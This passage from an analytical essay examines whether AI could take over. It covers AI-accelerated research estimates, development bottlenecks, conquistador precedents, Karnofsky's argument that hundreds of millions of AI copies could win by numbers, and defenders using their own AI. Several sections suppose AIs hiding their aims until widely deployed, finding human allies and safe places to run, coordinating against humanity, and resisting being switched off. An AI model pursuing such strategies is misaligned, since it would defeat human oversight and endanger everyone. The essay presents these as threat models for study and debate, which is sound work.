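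*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

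How much faster must the researchers be working to double the pace? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. **From models to software.** Models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. If both contribute equally and only the methods speed up, progress in methods has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra's range for this step is two to three times.
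2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their methods. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, and progress depends on the square root of each, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **Harder problems.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings the estimate to roughly ten.

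Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and the square root in the second step is an assumption. But if the calculation is even roughly right, it illustrates Amodei's marginal returns well. Researchers would work as though they had ten days for every day that passes, but the models would improve only twice as fast.

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck makes that harder to dismiss, while Ord's argument suggests that the acceleration will eventually stop growing. Both can be right, because the minimum generation time could be well below today's.

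Because METR measures progress per year, its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers now run more experiments or need fewer for each advance.

### From software to machines

With the same tenfold speedup in thinking, the engine would take 15.5 years instead of 20, which is only 1.3 times as fast. Suppose a software project also needs 20 cycles with three months of thought in each, but each version takes only a week to build and test. Human programmers would need 5.4 years. A designer who thinks 100 times as fast would need about five months, making it 12 times as fast as people at the software, but it would be only 1.3 times as fast at the engine.

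The quality of the feedback matters as well as its speed. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologist James Shanteau's work on which professions become good at their jobs. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become good because they practise similar tasks and soon find out how well they did. Intelligence analysts often don't, because every case is different and they may never learn whether they were right. Engineering tests usually give clear results, since a turbine blade either breaks or doesn't, but the results come slowly.

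METR's finding comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is a reason to expect AI to be worse at choosing what to build than at improving a machine with a known measure of success. But the models keep improving, so the researchers plan to repeat the test.

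The results for software carry over best to hardware that engineers can simulate accurately, such as the Princeton radio chips, and to materials that a laboratory can make and measure in hours, but badly to anything that has to survive for years. Engineers can shorten some endurance tests by making the conditions harsher. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every extra 10°C, so a test at 40°C above the normal temperature can reproduce four years of ageing in three months. The method fails if the extra heat causes damage that normal use wouldn't.

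A designer can also reduce testing by setting lower requirements for the product. A manufacturer who promises that a solar panel will last 25 years can't test that directly without waiting 25 years. Binder's panels have to last only one year, so a complete test takes one year. An AI designing weapons for a single short war might need very little endurance testing, though it would still have to find out whether the weapons worked.

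### Estimating one technology at a time

How much a superhuman designer gains therefore varies too much between technologies for a single multiplier to be very informative. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers estimate development times technology by technology, in three steps:

1. **Define a technology precisely.** Its example is a self-replicating space probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
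2. **State what the AI can do.** The analyst might assume AIs that can replace any remote worker and that each run on one high-end chip, or might specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. **Estimate how long development would take, or what resources it would need.** The analyst can then change the assumptions and see how much the answer changes.

Epoch AI thinks economic growth is a poor substitute for such estimates. Even if somebody knew that AI would make the world economy a hundred times larger, they wouldn't know whether it could build a biological weapon or molecular nanotechnology.

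Epoch AI argues that the analysis can start with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. This is its reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If the billion expert-level AIs could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the analysis would at least show what additional ability they needed, though it wouldn't show that smarter AIs would also fail.

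Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, Epoch AI cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying signals around the world through three satellites above the equator about 19 years before anyone could do it reliably. But Clarke and Tsiolkovsky showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it would take. The same is true of a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades.

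To predict how long development will take, an analyst has to estimate how many tests must follow one another and how long each one takes. The number of tests is particularly hard to predict because it depends on faults that nobody has found yet. Analysts could check the method on old technologies. For example, they could use what Whittle knew in 1930 to estimate how many rounds of testing a jet engine would need, then compare the estimate with the actual number.

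## How large a technological advantage an AI takeover would need

How long a technology takes to develop matters for takeover only if an AI needs that technology to take over. People disagree about what it would need, and most of them hold one of three views:

1. **It needs extraordinary technology.** An AI can't take control unless it builds things far beyond what humans can build at the time.
2. **A moderate edge is enough.** An AI with somewhat better machines, software or plans than its opponents could win if it used them well.
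3. **It needs no engineering edge at all.** An AI could win with existing technology, through sheer numbers, persuasion or its position in the economy.

Physical ceilings matter most if an AI needs extraordinary technology to take over, because low ceilings or slow experiments would then protect people. If a moderate advantage is enough, ceilings help only where existing technology is already very close to them, since a technology at half its ceiling still allows a twofold advantage. If the AI needs no advantage, ceilings hardly matter, because it could win with the same machines as everyone else.

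### Technology far beyond human reach

The best-known version of this scenario is Nick Bostrom's. As Holden Karnofsky summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), an AI improves itself until it has "cognitive superpowers", then out-plans everyone and develops cheap weapons that no human military can resist. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI works out how to build molecular machines and then builds them in secret.

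The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that getting from a blueprint to a working machine would take years of trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. When Lee raised this with Bostrom, he answered that a cleverer designer could pick a structure that works even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks fit together without being measured. A designer might skip tests this way, but would be restricted to structures that tolerate errors, and nobody knows whether any of those could do what Bostrom's scenario requires.

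Even people who expect such an AI may not expect it soon after human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI, 50% within ten years and 75% within fifty.

A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay arguing that superhuman AI is dangerous, points out that the length of this gap matters. If AIs about as good as people at programming and computer security exist for several years before far stronger ones arrive, defenders will have had time to use the weaker AIs to prepare. But those years are safe only if the weaker AIs can't themselves take over.

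### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be far ahead of humans in many ways, but argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a takeover. They point out that some human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, despite having the same brains.

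Kokotajlo (2020) looked at this example more closely in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* and added a Portuguese commander, Afonso de Albuquerque.

| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, from 1506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | About 500 men and 13 horses at first, about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 men, with some support from home |
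| Opponents | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The larger Inca empire, weakened by civil war and disease | Several rich states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Technology | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Strategy | Took the emperor hostage, then allied with cities that resented Aztec rule | Ambushed the emperor at a meeting, then ruled through him and later puppets | Seized ports that controlled trade, with help from local allies |
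| Result | Took the capital in two years | Took the capital quickly, but full control took until 1572 | Gained a chain of ports, but no empire |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with a modest advantage, little knowledge of the place and serious divisions in its own ranks. (Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.)

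Kokotajlo doesn't think technology fully explains the conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. The AI might then need only better software for existing machines.

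The Europeans' edge in Mexico and Peru was large, though moderate compared with the technology in science fiction. Armies in Europe and Asia had used metal weapons and horses for thousands of years, while the Europeans' opponents in the Americas had no cavalry and fought mostly with wood and stone. This resembles a paradigm jump more than a better version of the same machine, so it is weak evidence about an AI whose machines are 1.11 times as good as everyone else's. Afonso had a smaller edge, but he also achieved less. Kokotajlo says he completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

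The cases may also be unrepresentative. Kokotajlo argues that three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades can't be luck, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico.

### What the allies contributed

Cortés nearly failed too. In September 1519 he fought Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy that the Aztecs had been trying to subdue for decades. According to a 2007 *Military History* article on HistoryNet, Cortés had 300 Spaniards, and 50 were dead after several days of fighting. Each hour of hard fighting used up 400 to 700 pounds of crossbow bolts, bullets and gunpowder. He had at most 100 porters, each carrying 50 pounds, so his supplies would last seven to twelve hours. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated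 him simply by surrounding him.

The Tlaxcalans made peace with the Spaniards instead. According to the historian Ross Hassig, their rulers had to order their general four times to stop fighting, and he gave in only after they told the army to disobey him. HistoryNet explains that the Aztecs had surrounded Tlaxcala and would probably have conquered it within about twenty years. Battles in the region depended on keeping an unbroken front line, and the larger army usually won because it could stretch its line around the smaller one. The Tlaxcalans had just seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own line, and they had enough soldiers to exploit such gaps, which the Spaniards did not.

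By the end of the war, Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the forces fighting the Aztecs, and HistoryNet calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took the credit. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without Native allies. The historian Matthew Restall has argued that it was in many respects a civil war between Native peoples, according to a Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Restall attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel, not to superior cunning.

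This counts against Kokotajlo's theory about cunning, since the crucial decision was Tlaxcala's and the Tlaxcalans had good reasons for it. But they misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that a victorious city in the region normally taxed its subjects and otherwise left them alone, so Spain's allies didn't expect direct rule. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but most of the other allies fared worse.

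The history therefore suggests that a newcomer can gain control of a region if it has something a powerful local faction badly wants, not that a small force can overpower a large one. Kokotajlo imagines a version in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers become the real rulers. The AI's advantage would only need to make it a useful ally, and few physical ceilings are low enough to prevent that. But a government that needs AI can choose among several companies, whereas Tlaxcala had only one group of Spaniards to choose from.

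### What disease contributed

Smallpox arrived on the Mexican mainland in April or May 1520 with Narváez's expedition and reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, in September or October. The emperor Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the city on 30 June, died of it after ruling for only eighty days.

Historians disagree about how many people smallpox killed during the conquest of Mexico. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* puts the loss at 40% of the capital's population in a year, and doubts that Cortés could have won without the epidemic. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the epidemic was mild, like those in Europe at the time. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked Brooks's sources against many others and concluded that Brooks had misread some of them. McCaa thinks the toll was less than half the population but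 several times worse than in Europe, and doesn't choose between a fifth, a quarter and a third. One conquistador testified that more than a quarter had died, and that the war was shorter because the dead included so many warriors and lords.

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained the conquests in the Americas much better than technology or strategy did. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that the lesson applied only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Kokotajlo replied, among other things, that disease played no part in Afonso's victories and that smallpox killed people on both sides in the Americas. McCaa's evidence supports the point about smallpox, since the dead included Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had done most to keep the alliance with Cortés together.

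Kokotajlo also argued that if Cortés's enemies had started with 10,000 times his strength and disease had killed nine in ten of them, they would still have had 1,000 times his strength. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses. According to McCaa, far fewer than nine in ten died, but the dead included many of the leaders.

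Cortés had captured the previous emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived, which supports Kokotajlo. But he lost the capital before smallpox reached it and took it only afterwards, which supports Barnett. He also returned with far more allies, so nobody can tell from this one war how much of his later success was due to the epidemic.

### Moves outside the game

Another argument that an AI could take over without better machines uses tic-tac-toe as an analogy. A careful player can always force a draw, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't beat them within the rules. But in a real game, the opponent could try to win by distracting them, offering a bribe or changing the board while nobody is looking.

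People who make this argument call a domain *rich* if it meets two conditions. It has too many possible strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for humans to search through them all, and humans don't know enough about its rules to prove that a given outcome is impossible. Tic-tac-toe as an abstract game meets neither condition, but a game of it between two people in a room meets both, as do the internet, the human brain and the physical world.

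Even simple programs sometimes find strategies that nobody thought of. Researchers once used an evolutionary search program to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation, and it made a radio that picked up oscillations from a nearby computer. Pizarro did something similar when he beat the Inca emperor, who had a much larger army, by attacking at what was supposed to be a meeting.

This argument weakens the case based on physical ceilings, because an AI that wanted power could make its opponents' motors irrelevant instead of building better ones.

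However, an AI may have no winning move even if people can't rule one out. Defenders can also do unexpected things, such as cutting the power to a data centre. The complexity that stops humans from proving an AI can't win also makes it hard for the AI to know which of its ideas will work. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), Lee argues against Yudkowsky and Soares using their own claim that evolution is too complicated for anyone, however clever, to predict its specific results. Lee thinks the same is true of battles, elections and living things.

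### Numbers instead of inventions

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on AIs having superior intelligence or technology. He asks readers to imagine AIs that are about as capable as people, can do any job a person could do remotely, and for some reason all want to overthrow humanity. He thinks they might win because there could be so many of them.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run a huge number of copies on the same hardware. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and each copy needs 10^14 a second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so one copy uses about 3 × 10^21 calculations a year. The 10^30 calculations used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

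Karnofsky gets a similar result, several hundred million copies, from a report by Ajeya Cotra. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks a population this large with human skills would threaten civilisation even if it never invented anything remarkable.

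Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the computers would make a takeover harder, but he expects the AIs to wait until companies had put them to work throughout the economy, and then to find human allies and safe places to run. He also argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AIs wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another against everyone else.

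A lot therefore depends on coordination, which Karnofsky assumes from the start. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that his argument needs AIs to coordinate fluidly across their whole population, perhaps better than humans ever could. This is a serious gap, since large human populations often fail to overthrow small groups of rulers because they can't coordinate. Identical AI copies might coordinate more easily than strangers, because each could predict what the others would decide. But because they are identical, a developer who caught one copy plotting would also learn something about all the others.

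Physical ceilings have almost no bearing on these takeover scenarios. They limit how many calculations a chip can do per joule, but the AI population Karnofsky describes could run on the hardware that trained it. Faster industrial growth would later let it build more hardware without better designs. In Rodriguez's account of Kokotajlo's later views, whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. That route combines large numbers with superior intelligence, so it requires more than anything in the essay about the conquistadors.

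### Where power comes from

In the AI Impacts essay that also discusses headroom, Katja Grace doubts that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might work all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people have shared and built up over thousands of years, and from living among people who cooperate through banks, markets and the internet.

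If that is right, an AI twice as clever as any human could probably buy a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but it wouldn't get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. Grace therefore estimates that people who expect an AI slightly smarter than a person to produce even better weapons by itself are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

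What people can do also depends on whether they have a job, money, legal rights and others' trust. Humans may decide not to give AIs these things, and the money an AI earns will normally go to its owner. Grace also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants don't rule gnats despite being more intelligent. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume part of their conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which already includes the power to act.

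These are good reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman AI could take over, but they are weaker against a large population of AIs. Grace accepts that AIs could probably read humanity's accumulated knowledge and coordinate at least as well as people do. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers 3,000 to one. Grace says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

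Grace and Karnofsky disagree more about the position AIs would hold. Karnofsky expects companies to give AIs important roles because it is profitable. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can order materials, direct experiments, control robots and give people instructions. An AI with that much access would already have many of Bob's advantages over Alice. At least at first, its owners and governments decide how much access it gets.

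### Chess and the defenders' AI

Lee thinks chess has misled people about superhuman AI. In 2023 the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545, and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had 2839. The standard formula for expected scores gives Carlsen

1 / (1 + 10^((3545 - 2839)/400))

or about 1.7%, which means fewer than two points from 100 games. But chess has simple rules, and both players can see the whole board, so a program can look many moves ahead. Generals have to act on information that is incomplete and often wrong.

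Chess players also start with equal forces, which makes a small difference in skill decisive. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. A simple model of battle by the engineer Frederick Lanchester shows how much this could matter. Suppose two forces have A and B machines, and each machine destroys enemy machines at a rate of α on one side and β on the other. Then A falls at the rate βB and B falls at the rate αA, which means that

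αA² - βB²

stays the same throughout the battle. If the forces are equal in number and one side's machines are 10% better, that side destroys the whole enemy force and has 30% of its own machines left. But a side with 1% of all the machines faces 99 times as many as it has, so its machines would have to be 99², or about 9,800, times as good just to break even. The model exaggerates the importance of numbers when only a few machines can reach each other at once. Still, it explains why Cortés needed Tlaxcala, and why a moderate edge can be worth so much to a side that already has allies.

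Lee also points out that the scientists who built the atomic bomb and broke German codes didn't end up running their countries. Their discoveries were useless without enormous resources, which political leaders controlled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those scientists wanted their governments to win and had no plans to replace them.

In the 2023 essay, Lee adds that much valuable knowledge isn't public. Chip companies know things about making chips that nobody else does, and weapons makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. Lee therefore expects many specialised AIs rather than one that is best at everything. But if those companies all use models from the same few developers, the models will process much of that private knowledge.

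Lee's best argument is that humans would have AI too. A person who would lose to a chess program can run another copy of it, follow its advice and win about half the time. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. With leads of only months between developers, it might not be. Grace similarly argues that an AI that makes art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used AI tools.

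Grace expects humans with tools to do best on large, slow projects such as advanced science, where the time they spend consulting a tool hardly matters. They would do worse when events move quickly. Human defenders might therefore keep up with an AI in developing weapons but fall behind once fighting began, unless they let their own AIs act without asking permission.

All of this assumes that the defenders' AIs are on their side. Lee thinks developers could retrain copies of a rogue AI to help people, while Karnofsky worries that AIs worldwide might work together. Evidence about S-curves cannot settle that disagreement.

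### When a small edge decides

Relative performance is what counts in a contest, but a small edge is decisive in some systems and nearly worthless in others.

Suppose two trading firms receive the same news at the same moment and send orders by radio to an exchange 1,000 kilometres away. Both signals travel at the speed of light, so neither firm can make its signal any faster. The trip takes about 3.3 milliseconds. If one firm's route is 1% shorter, its order arrives 33 millionths of a second earlier and gets the whole trade, even though the other firm's system is 99% as good.

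Suppose two armies supply their troops with electric trucks, and one has motors that are 99% efficient while the other's are 90% efficient. The better motors deliver 10% more work from each battery charge, so the other army can compensate by charging 10% more batteries. Its disadvantage is much larger than that of the slower firm's radio route, but it probably won't decide the war.

Computer security can be like the trading example, because an attacker who finds a flaw one day before the defenders do may get in. Moving supplies, generating electricity and making steel are more like the trucks.
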